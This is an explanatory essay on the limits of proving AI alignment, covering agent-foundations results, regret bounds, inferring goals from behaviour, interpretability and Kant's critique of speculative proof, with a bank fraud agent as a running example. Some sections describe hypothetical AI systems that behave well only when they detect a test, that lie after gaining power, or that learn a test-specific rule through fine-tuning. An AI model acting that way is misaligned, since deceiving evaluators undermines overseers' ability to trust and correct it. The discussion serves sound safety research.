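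Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains an endless chain of weaker and weaker theories, known as Marcello's Waterfall. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI workshop, explains that an agent that relies on this chain may put off its goal forever, a problem called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is to refund a customer at some point. Today's agent can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the refund happens, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the customer never gets the money.

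A modified waterfall avoids the paradox, but its agents still can't trust exact copies of themselves, so they want to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code. Without such a construction, an agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe in the future.

Another design, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself, but only about later decisions. Suppose one copy spends an hour proving that a complicated refund is safe and then pays it. A second copy faced with an identical refund must repeat the hour's work, even though it knows that the first copy acts only on proofs.

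Most of these agents can't trust their own notes either. If an agent runs short of memory and writes a theorem in a notebook, it can later conclude that T proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "T proves p", or on "T proves that T proves p", as it would on p. This makes the notebook usable, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two copies or the original problem of the successor.

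Some of this distrust is useful. A commenter on the post imagined a perfect predictor telling an agent that the agent is about to make a certain transfer. The agent knows that it makes only safe transfers, so it concludes that this one is safe and makes it. The same reasoning would lead it to make any transfer the predictor named. At least one version of the agent therefore has to check that the transfer is safe, and the post's author changed the problem to require this.

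A different approach replaces proof with probability. Paul Christiano devised a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Its information about its own probabilities can be arbitrarily precise but never exact, and this inexactness is enough to avoid contradiction. However, the system is subject to a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox, and according to the workshop post, it was unclear whether the system overcame the Löbian obstacle. Logical induction is a later method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

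*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and studies agents that maximise expected utility. Its simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete plan for every possible observation at the outset. The theorem assumes that how well the agent does depends only on its behaviour, not on how it came to behave that way. A plan that includes rewriting itself then does no better than a plan for the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent works out all its actions in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid.

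They also prove a theorem about an agent that chooses each action only when it is needed. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability r, the expected payoff is 5r dollars for pressing red and 10(1 − r) dollars for pressing green. It therefore presses red when r is above two thirds, although always pressing green would earn twice as much as always pressing red.

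The theorem needs an assumption to exclude such cases, and Demski and colleagues themselves call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They add that theorems of this kind are still far from giving much practical advice. Even a better theorem would not show that an agent's goals are good, because an agent with bad goals could have just as little reason to change them.

### What a bound on regret promises

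An agent with a stable goal may still know too little about its environment to pursue that goal well. Learning theory measures the effect of this ignorance by the learner's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for its environment. If the best policy's expected reward over n steps is V* and the learner's is V, the regret is V* − V.

Suppose the bank can show customers one of two warnings before a large transfer and doesn't know which works better. It scores 1 when a customer abandons the transfer and 0 otherwise. The bank's regret is how far its total score falls short of what it would have scored by always showing the better warning. Exp3, a standard algorithm for such choices, has an expected regret of at most √(2nK ln K) over n choices among K options, if the bank tunes it for n in advance. With two warnings, this limit is about 17 for 100 customers, or 0.17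 per customer. For a million customers, it is about 1,700, or less than 0.002 per customer.

This guarantee holds whatever customers do, even if their habits change, because it compares the algorithm only with the better single wording over the whole period. But it applies only to the score, which also counts customers who abandon legitimate transfers, so the algorithm may learn to frighten honest people and still have very low regret.

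### Traps

Learning by trial and error also requires that the learner can recover from its mistakes. For example, a machine might have two levers. In environment A, each pull of the right lever earns a reward of 1, but pulling the left lever permanently ends all reward. In environment B, the levers are swapped. The optimal policy for each environment earns a total reward of n over n steps.

Before its first pull, the learner has seen nothing that distinguishes A from B. Let q be the probability that it pulls the left lever first. In A, it loses everything with probability q, so its regret is at least qn. In B, its regret is at least (1 − q)n. These two bounds add up to n, so the regret is at least n/2 in at least one environment. No learner, however intelligent, can do well in both, and one that never pulls a lever earns nothing in either.

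If the learner lost only 10 points by pulling the wrong lever, it could try that lever once and then avoid it. Standard regret bounds therefore usually assume there are no traps, either because the environment restarts regularly or because the learner can always recover from a mistake. The bank can come close to meeting this assumption by keeping transfers small and reversible. The assumption fails for irreversible harms, which are a large part of why people want a proof of safety.

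One remedy is to let the learner ask for help. In 2019 the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound for what she calls delegative reinforcement learning, in which the learner may hand some decisions to an adviser. The bound assumes that the adviser never falls into a trap and at least occasionally takes the best action. With such an adviser, the learner can find the safe lever without risking a pull of its own. The result covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The bank could use a fraud specialist as the adviser, but the guarantee would apply only if the specialist never approved a ruinous transfer, which nobody can prove about a person.

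### When no hypothesis is exactly right

Kosoy's wider programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents and eventually to prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Much of the work deals with realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues needed the same assumption for their bound on harm. The assumption is almost certainly false for the bank's agent, which can't store an exact description of every customer, every swindler and the computers it runs on.

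Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads over tails would not be unusual, and the learner would then favour the 70% hypothesis by more than 10³⁶ to 1. Later it might become just as certain of the 30% hypothesis. It never concludes that the coin is fair, because that isn't one of the hypotheses it considers.

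Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to weaken this assumption. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of environments, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For the bank, one might be "at most one in a thousand transfers to accounts over ten years old is fraudulent, and anything may happen with the others". The learner judges each policy by how it would do in the worst environment in the set. The most it can guarantee under a hypothesis H is

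V(H) = max_π min_{e ∈ H} (expected reward of policy π in environment e)

A regret bound in this theory guarantees that, for every H on the learner's list, if the true environment belongs to H, the learner will earn almost V(H) in the long run. The learner therefore needs only a partial description of the world that is true.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, as with the cautious world models in Guaranteed Safe AI, because V(H) can only fall as H allows more possibilities. Traps also remain a problem, because a learner can't discover which partial description is true if it can't recover from its first wrong guess.

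The agenda is still active. According to *Agent Foundations*, a topic page on LessWrong, Kosoy's last full status report dates from April 2023. She has since published several papers on learning theory, most recently the three-part series *Stringological sequence prediction*, which appeared between April and September 2026. The results in this line of work are mainly about mathematically defined learning problems and algorithms, not about networks that have already been trained.

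### Whether a trained network meets the conditions

A bank that wants to apply one of these theorems to its agent has to show that the agent meets the theorem's conditions. That is a claim about a particular set of parameters, and it needs separate proof or evidence.

An agent built on a language model doesn't act only on proofs in a fixed theory, so neither the Löbian obstacle nor the designs that avoid it apply directly. In the abstract of *Vingean Reflection* (2015), reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares call it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied proof-based agents because they had no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

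They hoped the work would carry over to more realistic agents. One reviewer, in a document from the funder Open Philanthropy, said MIRI believes that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical reasoners, though a note in the document qualifies this. The evidence is mixed, since Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning but the procrastination paradox does to Christiano's system.

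Theorems about learning also depend on conditions that trained networks don't meet. Gradient descent, the method used to train almost all neural networks, adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce a measure of error called the loss. It has a regret bound that grows only with √n over n steps if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss halfway between any two settings of the parameters is never higher than the average of the losses at those settings. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the bound doesn't apply.

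The small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows why this condition fails. Swapping its two units changes the list of parameters but not the outputs. Halfway between the original list and the swapped one, each unit computes ReLU(x₁) and contributes to y with a weight of 0, so y is 0 for every input. Even if the original and swapped networks are both perfect, the one halfway between them is useless. People know from experience, rather than from the bound, that gradient descent still often trains large networks very well.

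A network might also meet a theorem's condition only most of the time. An agent that acted on valid proofs in 99.9% of cases would still make a thousand transfers without a valid proof in every million, and a theorem about agents that always act on proofs does not bound the damage from those transfers.

Impossibility results can be easier to apply to trained systems. The lever argument does not depend on how the learner works, so it also holds for every trained network. No training method can produce a system that reliably avoids a trap when nothing it has observed indicates where the trap is.

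### The dispute over theory without experiments

Researchers disagree about how much this gap matters. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair (2025) defends working on agents without running experiments. He argues that powerful agents don't exist yet and that current AI models don't display what he is trying to understand. He thinks researchers already have the information they need and only need to understand it. He mainly compares this work to computer science, where people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

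An anonymous commenter objected that only experiments can show whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real. The commenter argued that people remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger number that didn't, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. Researchers can already test their ideas on humans and somewhat agent-like AI models, and the commenter saw no reason to expect a theory of agents that applies to neither to apply to the first powerful AI. Another reader, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which critics accuse of making no testable predictions.

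The commenter aysja answered that many basic scientific concepts came from thinking rather than experiment, including Einstein's ideas about simultaneity and Turing's machines. The anonymous critic replied that such ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested and corrected them. Altair said he had not meant to rule out all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and although he didn't yet have a theory to check after more than three years of work, he intends to apply it once he does.

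Readers also questioned Altair's account of Turing. They thought Turing wrote his 1936 paper to settle a problem in pure mathematics, not to help people build computers. Altair accepted that he might be wrong. The correction weakens his comparison a little, because the theory of computation is then weaker evidence of how well people can plan a theory around a future technology.

Cole Wyeth gave the most concrete defence. He had predicted that large language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at a task based on Solomonoff induction, and apparently they did. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Wyeth calls the evidence "very loose", but it counters the charge that the theory makes no testable predictions. It doesn't support a claim about goals, because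 two systems can predict equally well and use their predictions for different ends.

The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that theory clarifies concepts. For example, applying Löb's theorem to agents showed, without any experiment, that it is an easy mistake to assume that an agent that trusts its own reasoning can also trust a copy of itself. It is less clear whether a future theory of agents will be as neat as the theory of computation. Mateusz Bagiński suggested in the same discussion that it may look more like the study of complex systems, in which researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate many others. A separate objection, modelled on Kant, is that pure theory cannot establish facts about agents at all.

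Even Altair wants a theory that makes predictions about current and near-future systems, so he and his critics agree that someone must eventually compare the theory with real systems. To apply a theorem about agents with certain goals to a trained network, researchers must find out what the network's goals are, and the most readily available evidence is its behavior.

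## Whether behaviour can show what a system's goals are

The bank can record all of its agent's behaviour, such as the transfers it approves and the cases it passes to a specialist. The statement "the agent is trying to stop fraud" is a claim about the agent's goal. It explains the recorded behaviour and also implies something about situations that are not in the records. If the claim is true, the bank can expect the agent to act against new kinds of fraud as well.

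### What a goal might be

People mean different things when they say a machine has a goal, and what a proof would have to show depends on which they mean.

A statement about a system's goals may be a summary of its behaviour, much as economists infer a shopper's preferences from purchases (revealed preference). Having the goal of stopping fraud then means doing whatever stops fraud in every possible situation. A proof that an agent has this goal would be about the function from its inputs to its actions, and would have to cover an enormous set of inputs. Mistakes are a problem for this account. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

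Others use "goal" to mean something inside the system that causes its behaviour. The agent's network might contain a pattern of activity that represents how much money swindlers will get, while the rest of the network selects actions that keep this amount low. A proof that the agent has such a goal would be about the network's parameters. It would need an exact definition of "represents" and would have to show that the pattern controls the agent's choices.

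The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated goals as descriptions that are useful for predicting behaviour. Someone who assumes that a chess program wants to protect its queen can predict many of its moves without knowing its code. On this view, a proof about an agent's goals would show that a description predicts the agent's actions with a stated accuracy over a stated set of situations. If two descriptions predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct.

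*Kantian Fallibilist Ethics for AI Alignment* (Chaly, 2024) discusses the view, held by some philosophers, that only living, sentient beings can have goals. Even if the bank accepted this view, it would still need to know whether its agent will keep acting as if it wanted to stop fraud.

### One policy and three sets of goals

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer can infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They focus on people because designers would like AI systems to learn human preferences this way, but their argument applies to anything that chooses actions, including the bank's network.

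Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every situation. All the agent's skill and biases belong to the planner. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer wants to find R but can see only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

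Suppose the bank's network approves a payment of £50 to a customer's landlord and refuses a payment of £9,000 to an account opened an hour ago. Let R assign 1 to each of these decisions and 0 to its opposite. At least three pairs then fit the network's behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | Why the network makes these decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | R | Each decision earns 1, and the alternative earns 0 |
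| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −R | Each decision earns −1, and the alternative earns 0 |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed policy whatever the reward | 0 for every action | The planner already contains the policy |

The same construction works for the whole policy if R gives 1 to whatever the network does with each request. The records fit equally well with a network that aims to stop fraud and is good at it, as the bank hopes, and with one that aims to make fraud succeed and is perfectly bad at it.

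Choosing the simplest explanation does little to narrow down the pairs if simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program), as Armstrong and Mindermann do. A program that describes the simplest pair that fits the policy can also compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table, so each of them is almost as simple as the simplest pair. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so a realistic description of an agent is never much simpler than its exact opposite. This holds for any programming language in which these steps are short, and a language in which they are long would have to be designed that way on purpose.

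Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that the realistic description of a human is much more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour a wrong answer. This is only a conjecture, and their evidence is about human biases and disagreements over what is rational. A trained network's aims might be quite simple, but even then the problem of the opposite sign would remain.

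All three pairs lead to the same decision on every request, so if the bank knew the whole policy, it could judge the network without choosing between them. The choice matters when somebody changes the planner and keeps the reward. Suppose the bank upgrades its agent to plan better. An agent that wanted to stop fraud would stop more of it, while an agent that had been trying incompetently to help swindlers would start to succeed.

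A system that serves people faces the same difficulty, because it is supposed to get them what they want without copying their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the system does, some reward function fits all its observations and gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

### Infinitely many rules that fit the tests

In practice the bank knows only part of its agent's policy. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that, for large language models, this makes alignment impossible to establish. His argument runs roughly as follows:

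1. A language model can face an unlimited number of situations, and people need to know how it will behave in all of them.
2. Any evidence that researchers collect, from tests or from the model's internals, covers a tiny part of those situations.
3. For every aligned rule that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned rules fit it equally well.
4. So no research can establish that the model has learned an aligned rule until it is too late.

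Arvan's example of a misaligned rule is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. That date has passed, but the example works with any future date. He adds that no model has ever had power over humanity, so no test has covered that situation.

The argument builds on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He defined "grue" to describe anything that is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds dug up after that date.

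Step 3 is true, but step 4 doesn't follow from it, because two rules can fit the evidence equally well without being equally likely. Suppose that before any tests, the bank assigns a probability of 1 in 2,000 to the rule "refuse fraud for one year, then approve it", 1 in 4,000 to the same rule with two years, 1 in 8,000 with three years, and so on. There are infinitely many such rules, but their probabilities add up to 1 in 1,000. The bank therefore can't judge the risk of misalignment from the number of misaligned rules. Arvan is right that test results alone can't exclude every misaligned rule.

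The bank can exclude some of these rules without testing. Its original network receives the hour but not the date, so as long as its parameters stay fixed, it can't follow a rule that changes on a particular day. An agent that reads emails can find out the date, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a more specific reason for doubt, which is that a system may behave differently when it has signs that a test is under way. Let z stand for any information available to the system that differs, on average, between tests and real use. Invented transfers might contain too many round sums, for example. The main theorem has three premises:

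- Testers observe the system in only a finite set of interactions.
- The system's actions may depend on z.
- There are two hypotheses about the system's alignment that agree on what it does throughout the tests and disagree about what it does elsewhere.

No test of this kind can reveal which hypothesis is true, however many times it is repeated. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the system's responses. Every response has the same probability under both hypotheses, so every record does too, as does any verdict a tester might base on the records. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

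The last premise contains nearly the whole conclusion, so the theorem is hard to dispute but limited in what it establishes. It does not show how often training produces systems that behave well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and says that it does not make tests useless and that good behaviour does not imply deception.

A simulation illustrates how much a test can miss. Two agents cross a grid with deadly lava and a bridge. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but appear only half the time in real use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes risky shortcuts where guardrails are sparse. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48%.

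Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on this gap:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action between tests and real use. I is the mutual information between z and the setting (test or real use), which measures how much z reveals about the setting. If z identifies the setting correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, I is about 0.005 and V is at most about 0.1. To guarantee that V is no more than 1 in 10,000, the bank would have to reduce I to five billionths. Even then, with fifty million transfers a day, about 5,000 decisions a day could differ from those in tests.

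The bank can make its tests more realistic by using copies of genuine requests. But it can't copy a situation that has never happened, such as the first day the agent controls every account, and the agent could take the newness of that situation as a sign that it isn't a test.

Santos-Grueiro reports that ordinary fine-tuning easily gave a small language model a rule with a special case for tests, and uses this to challenge the hope that training avoids such rules because it favours simple ones. However, the training examples explicitly asked for the rule, so the result is weak evidence that networks would learn one unprompted.

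### Whether the arguments prove too much

Similar reasoning applies to almost anything people learn from experience. Every observation of gravity fits the theory that gravity will stop working next year, yet nobody concludes that physicists are ignorant about gravity. A cashier who has been honest for twenty years may be waiting for a large enough sum to steal. Arvan's remedy has the same weakness. He thinks society can control AI only the way it controls people, through policing, incentives and deterrence. But whoever designs the incentives must predict from limited evidence how the AI will respond to them.

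*Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a LessWrong post, accepts that people can safely trust simple explanations of nature, but argues that they cannot safely trust simple explanations of language models, because learning algorithms can have complex and unintended effects as conditions change. This is a good reason to distrust a general appeal to simplicity, but it turns the problem into a question of which rules training tends to produce, which researchers can investigate.

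A bias towards simple solutions may even make things worse. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that when the values a learner should learn are complex, this bias may lead it to a simple and dangerous solution instead. The labels in the bank's records fit both "stop fraud" and "stop whatever customers report", and the second may well be easier to learn. The bank has more reason to worry about a few natural rules like these, which agree on past transfers, than about a rule that changes on an arbitrary date.

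Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. People cannot reach these judgements from observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, so they must also share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

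All three arguments seem to show that behaviour is evidence about goals only when combined with assumptions about the agent. This rules out proving a person's or a machine's goals from behaviour alone, but we can still have well-supported beliefs about them. The assumptions are easier to defend for people than for trained agents. A manager who hires a cashier knows a lot about other people and can expect the cashier to resemble them, whereas a trained agent may resemble people in little besides what it writes.

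### Kant on hidden motives

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child. The customers get honest service, but that isn't enough reason for them to believe the merchant acts from duty, because fair prices are also good for trade.

Kant later generalises the point (4:406–408 in the standard numbering). The moral worth of an action depends on the principle behind it, and nobody can see that principle. Even people who examine themselves carefully and find no motive except duty can't rule out that a hidden impulse of self-love was the real cause. So we can't be completely certain from experience that anyone has ever acted purely from duty.

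The merchant's case is much like that of the bank's two imagined agents, one of which aims to stop fraud and the other to stop only reported fraud. In both cases the visible conduct fits both a welcome motive and an unwelcome one, and observing more of the same conduct doesn't help tell them apart.

Kant was interested in the moral worth of actions, whereas the bank wants to know what its agent will do next. An agent that refuses fraud only to earn a reward is good enough for the bank as long as refusing is rewarded. The motive becomes important when circumstances change. Kant comes closer to the modern discussion when he observes that a person who is truthful only out of fear of the consequences may sometimes find it very advantageous to lie.

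His claim is also more modest than Arvan's, since he denies complete certainty but not reliable belief. It is broader in one respect than Santos-Grueiro's theorem, because it covers what people find when they look inward as well as what others see them do.

Kant used the passage to argue that the concept of duty must come from reason, not experience. He held that reason would require honesty between friends even if no honest friend had ever existed. He was not proposing a way to assess people, and the argument is separate from his critique of speculative proof, which concerns objects beyond any possible experience.

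Chaly quotes this passage to argue that AI can't learn to imitate a moral agent because there are no data to learn from, but Kant's words don't support a conclusion that strong. Even if nobody can be certain which actions people performed from duty, records of human behaviour may still include many of them, and machine learning can often use uncertain labels. The passage does imply that nobody could build a dataset in which every motive is labelled with certainty.

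### Inspecting and altering a network

Researchers can record and change every number that a network computes, so they can do something like copying it, removing one of its motives and checking whether it still behaves the same way. Nobody can do this with the merchant to see whether he would still charge the child a fair price.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns only outward behaviour, and the same paper suggests adding internal states to the test records. A tester may then be able to distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same actions but different internal states on some requests.

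Activation patching can distinguish the bank's two agents even if they have made identical decisions on every request. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that seems to represent whether the customer will report the transfer. They run an agent on a fraudulent request, which it refuses. Then they run it again on the same request, but replace that pattern with the one recorded during an honest transfer and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent now approves the request, its refusal depended on the expected report. If it still refuses, it was responding to something else.

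Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* that such interventions give evidence about causes, whereas the popular tools LIME and SHAP, which explain an output after the fact, show only correlations. They want designers to plan for this kind of inspection from the start instead of using it only to diagnose problems.

However, the researchers have to interpret the pattern correctly. If customers reported nearly every fraud in the records, a pattern that seems to represent reports may represent fraud, which is the same ambiguity the researchers faced when they looked only at behaviour. The researchers can construct requests where fraud and reports differ, such as a fraud that the victim would never notice, but they have to think of the distinction first.

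Two systems can also differ internally without differing in their goals, as when two units of a network swap places. Inspection does not completely settle whether an agent is pursuing a goal or its opposite. If one part of an agent scores each action and another part picks the highest score, somebody could still insist that the scores are penalties and the agent is anti-rational. Ruling this out requires only the mild normative assumption that a system wants what it consistently selects, which few people would reject.

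Arvan argues that studying a network's internals does not help, because researchers can study them in only a few situations. This is true of the activity they record while the network runs, but not of the parameters, which are the same in every situation. His objection is stronger in practice for large language models, because nobody can yet prove much from their parameters.

Specialists disagree about how far interpretability tools will improve. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. It mentions that Google DeepMind researchers gave lower priority in March 2025 to sparse autoencoders, their leading method. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into separate features that people can try to name. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,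 was optimistic that researchers would have something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years.

Such a scanner would help the bank only if its staff could recognise a safe goal in the picture. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects lasting alignment rather than a shallow rule that happens to work under test conditions.

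## Kant on the limits of speculative proof and on belief without it

In the *Groundwork*, Kant denied that experience can show with certainty why anyone acts. Four years earlier, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), he had asked what people can know without relying on experience. He mainly criticized metaphysics, in which philosophers claimed to prove by reasoning alone that the soul is immortal or that God exists. Kant argued that nobody can prove or disprove such things. He still thought that people could be right to believe in God, for reasons that don't amount to a proof.

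### Why concepts need experience

Kant thought that knowing an object takes two capacities. Sensibility gives people intuitions, his word for direct representations of single things, such as the sight of a particular dog. The understanding brings intuitions under concepts, such as "dog". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Critique of Metaphysics* quotes his claim that "concepts without intuitions are empty". For example, someone with a clear concept of a unicorn knows what would count as one, but can't tell from the concept alone whether any exist.

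Kant also distinguished analytic from synthetic judgments. An analytic judgment, such as "every triangle has three angles", spells out what a concept already contains. A synthetic judgment adds something to the concept. "Gold doesn't rust" is synthetic for a person who thinks of gold only as a heavy yellow metal, and that person can learn it only by examining some gold.

"Every event has a cause" is a harder case. It is synthetic, because the concept of something happening doesn't contain the concept of a cause, yet no number of observations could show that it holds without exception. Kant tried to prove it by arguing that people couldn't experience events at all if it were false. Someone looking at a house can start with the roof or the cellar, and the order of these perceptions doesn't mean the house is changing. Someone watching a ship drift downstream can't choose to see it further down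 first. To recognise the ship's movement as an event, the observer must take the order of its positions as fixed by a rule, and Kant argued that this requires a causal law.

If this proof works, it covers all possible experience, but it gives no reason to extend the principle further. Possible experience includes much that nobody has seen. For example, Kant thought people could know from the movement of iron filings that a magnetic matter exists, although human senses are too coarse to perceive it, because causal laws connect it with things people do perceive.

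### Speculative reason and its illusions

Kant calls theoretical knowledge speculative if it concerns an object that no experience can reach. Speculative reason seeks knowledge of such objects from concepts alone. A theologian who infers a creator from the existence of matter is speculating in this sense, because the creator is supposed to lie outside nature, while a doctor who infers the cause of a fever is not, because both the fever and its cause belong to nature.

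Kant maintains that the principle of causality has no meaning outside experience. His argument shows at most that people aren't justified in using the principle there. This is a weaker claim, because a principle can be true where nobody can justify it. But the weaker claim is enough against the theologian, who is offering a proof and so has to justify every principle in it.

He also explains why people keep making this mistake. Anyone who wants to understand something looks for the conditions on which it depends, then for the conditions of those conditions, and so on. Continuing this search is sensible, but people easily turn the instruction to keep looking into the claim that the whole series of conditions already exists, and with it something unconditioned that depends on nothing else. Kant calls this transcendental illusion, and he thinks it persists even after someone has recognized it,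 just as the rising moon still looks larger to an astronomer who knows that it isn't.

In this way people arrive at the ideas of the soul, the world as a complete whole, and God. Kant thinks one can argue equally well that the world had a beginning in time and that it didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason*, he hoped that showing the limits of reason would save it from the scepticism that such contradictions can lead to.

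### The ontological proof

The ontological proof starts from the concept of God and uses no experience. Anselm of Canterbury proposed it in the eleventh century and Descartes revived it in the seventeenth. Mattey, in *Critique of Pure Reason Lecture Notes*, sets out the version that Kant attacks in fourteen steps, which come down to these:

1. The concept of a being with every reality (every positive quality) contains no contradiction, so such a being is possible.
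2. Existence is one of these realities, so the concept includes it.
3. Anyone who denies that the being exists therefore contradicts the concept.
4. So the being exists, and exists necessarily.

Kant first objects to the comparison with geometry that made this seem plausible. A triangle must have three angles, but only if there is a triangle. It is contradictory to accept the triangle and deny its angles, but not to deny both. Similarly, "God is omnipotent" may be necessarily true, but someone who says there is no God denies the omnipotence too, without contradiction.

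He then asks whether "this being exists" is analytic or synthetic. If it is analytic, the defender included existence in the concept from the start and the proof only repeats that assumption, which Kant calls a miserable tautology. If it is synthetic, denying it involves no contradiction, so step 3 fails.

The best-known objection is that "being" is not a real predicate, meaning that it adds nothing to the concept of a thing. A hundred real thalers (German silver coins) contain not a penny more than a hundred possible ones, since otherwise the concept would be of a different sum. The real coins do make their owner richer, but people have to look in the purse to find out whether the coins exist, because they can't learn this from the concept of a hundred thalers.

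This is consistent with Kant's claim that statements of existence are synthetic, although the two can seem to conflict because synthetic judgments add something. A statement of existence adds the claim that something in the world matches the concept, not a further feature of the thing. Later logicians made the point more exact. In the system that Gottlob Frege introduced in 1879, "dragons don't exist" means that the number of dragons is zero and attributes no property to any dragon.

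Kant finally withdraws his concession, made for the sake of argument, that a being with every reality is possible. A concept without contradictions may still have no possible object. We can tell from experience which objects of the senses are really possible, but we have no way to tell this about such a being, so Kant concludes that Leibniz failed to show that it is possible.

### The cosmological proof

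The cosmological proof begins with a single fact of experience, that something exists. I exist, and my existence depends on something else. That depends on something further, and the series can't go back forever, so there must be a being that exists necessarily. The next step is to show that this being is God, on the ground that only a being with every reality could exist necessarily.

Kant argues that this second half no longer relies on experience. Observation doesn't reveal what a necessary being is like, so the defender looks through concepts for one that guarantees necessary existence and picks the concept of the most real being. But if that concept guarantees necessary existence, the ontological proof would have been enough by itself.

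Kant supports the charge with a short derivation. Suppose that every necessary being is a most real being. Then, if there is a necessary being, at least one most real being is necessary. But the concept of a most real being determines all of that being's qualities, so any two such beings would be exactly alike. Every most real being therefore exists necessarily, which is the conclusion of the ontological proof.

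The defender can answer the condition "if there is a necessary being" by claiming to know from experience that there is one, and so never has to derive existence from a concept. Mattey also thinks Kant states this part of his case badly. The proof still faces Kant's other objections that it applies the principle of causality beyond the sensible world and assumes without proof that a series of causes can't be infinite. Even if a necessary being exists, nothing shows that it has every reality, because Kant can find no contradiction in a limited being that exists necessarily.

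### The proof from design

Kant thought the proof from design, which he called physico-theological, was the oldest and clearest of the three proofs of God's existence and deserved respect. It starts from the observation that the world is full of order that seems to serve purposes. Things would not have arranged themselves this way, so an intelligent cause arranged them, and since the parts fit together, there is probably only one such cause.

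Kant does not challenge most of this argument, including the comparison between nature and houses, ships or watches, but he disputes how much it proves. An arrangement is evidence that somebody arranged the material, not that somebody created it. The proof can therefore establish at most an architect of the world, whose plans are limited by the available material.

The design argument also can't show that the architect is all-powerful or all-wise. People have observed a finite amount of order, so they can infer only a cause with enough power and wisdom to produce that much. Calling this power "immense" only compares it with the speaker's own. David Hume had made a similar objection, and Kant considered Hume's arguments very strong. To get from a very capable architect to God, the defender has to abandon observation and use the cosmological proof, which depends on the ontological proof. The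 defender argues that the world's order is contingent and so needs a necessary cause, then identifies that cause as the most real being.

### Why Kant thought there were no other proofs

Kant claims that speculative reason has only three ways of proving God's existence. A proof either uses experience or doesn't. If it does, it starts either from particular features of the world or from the fact that something exists.

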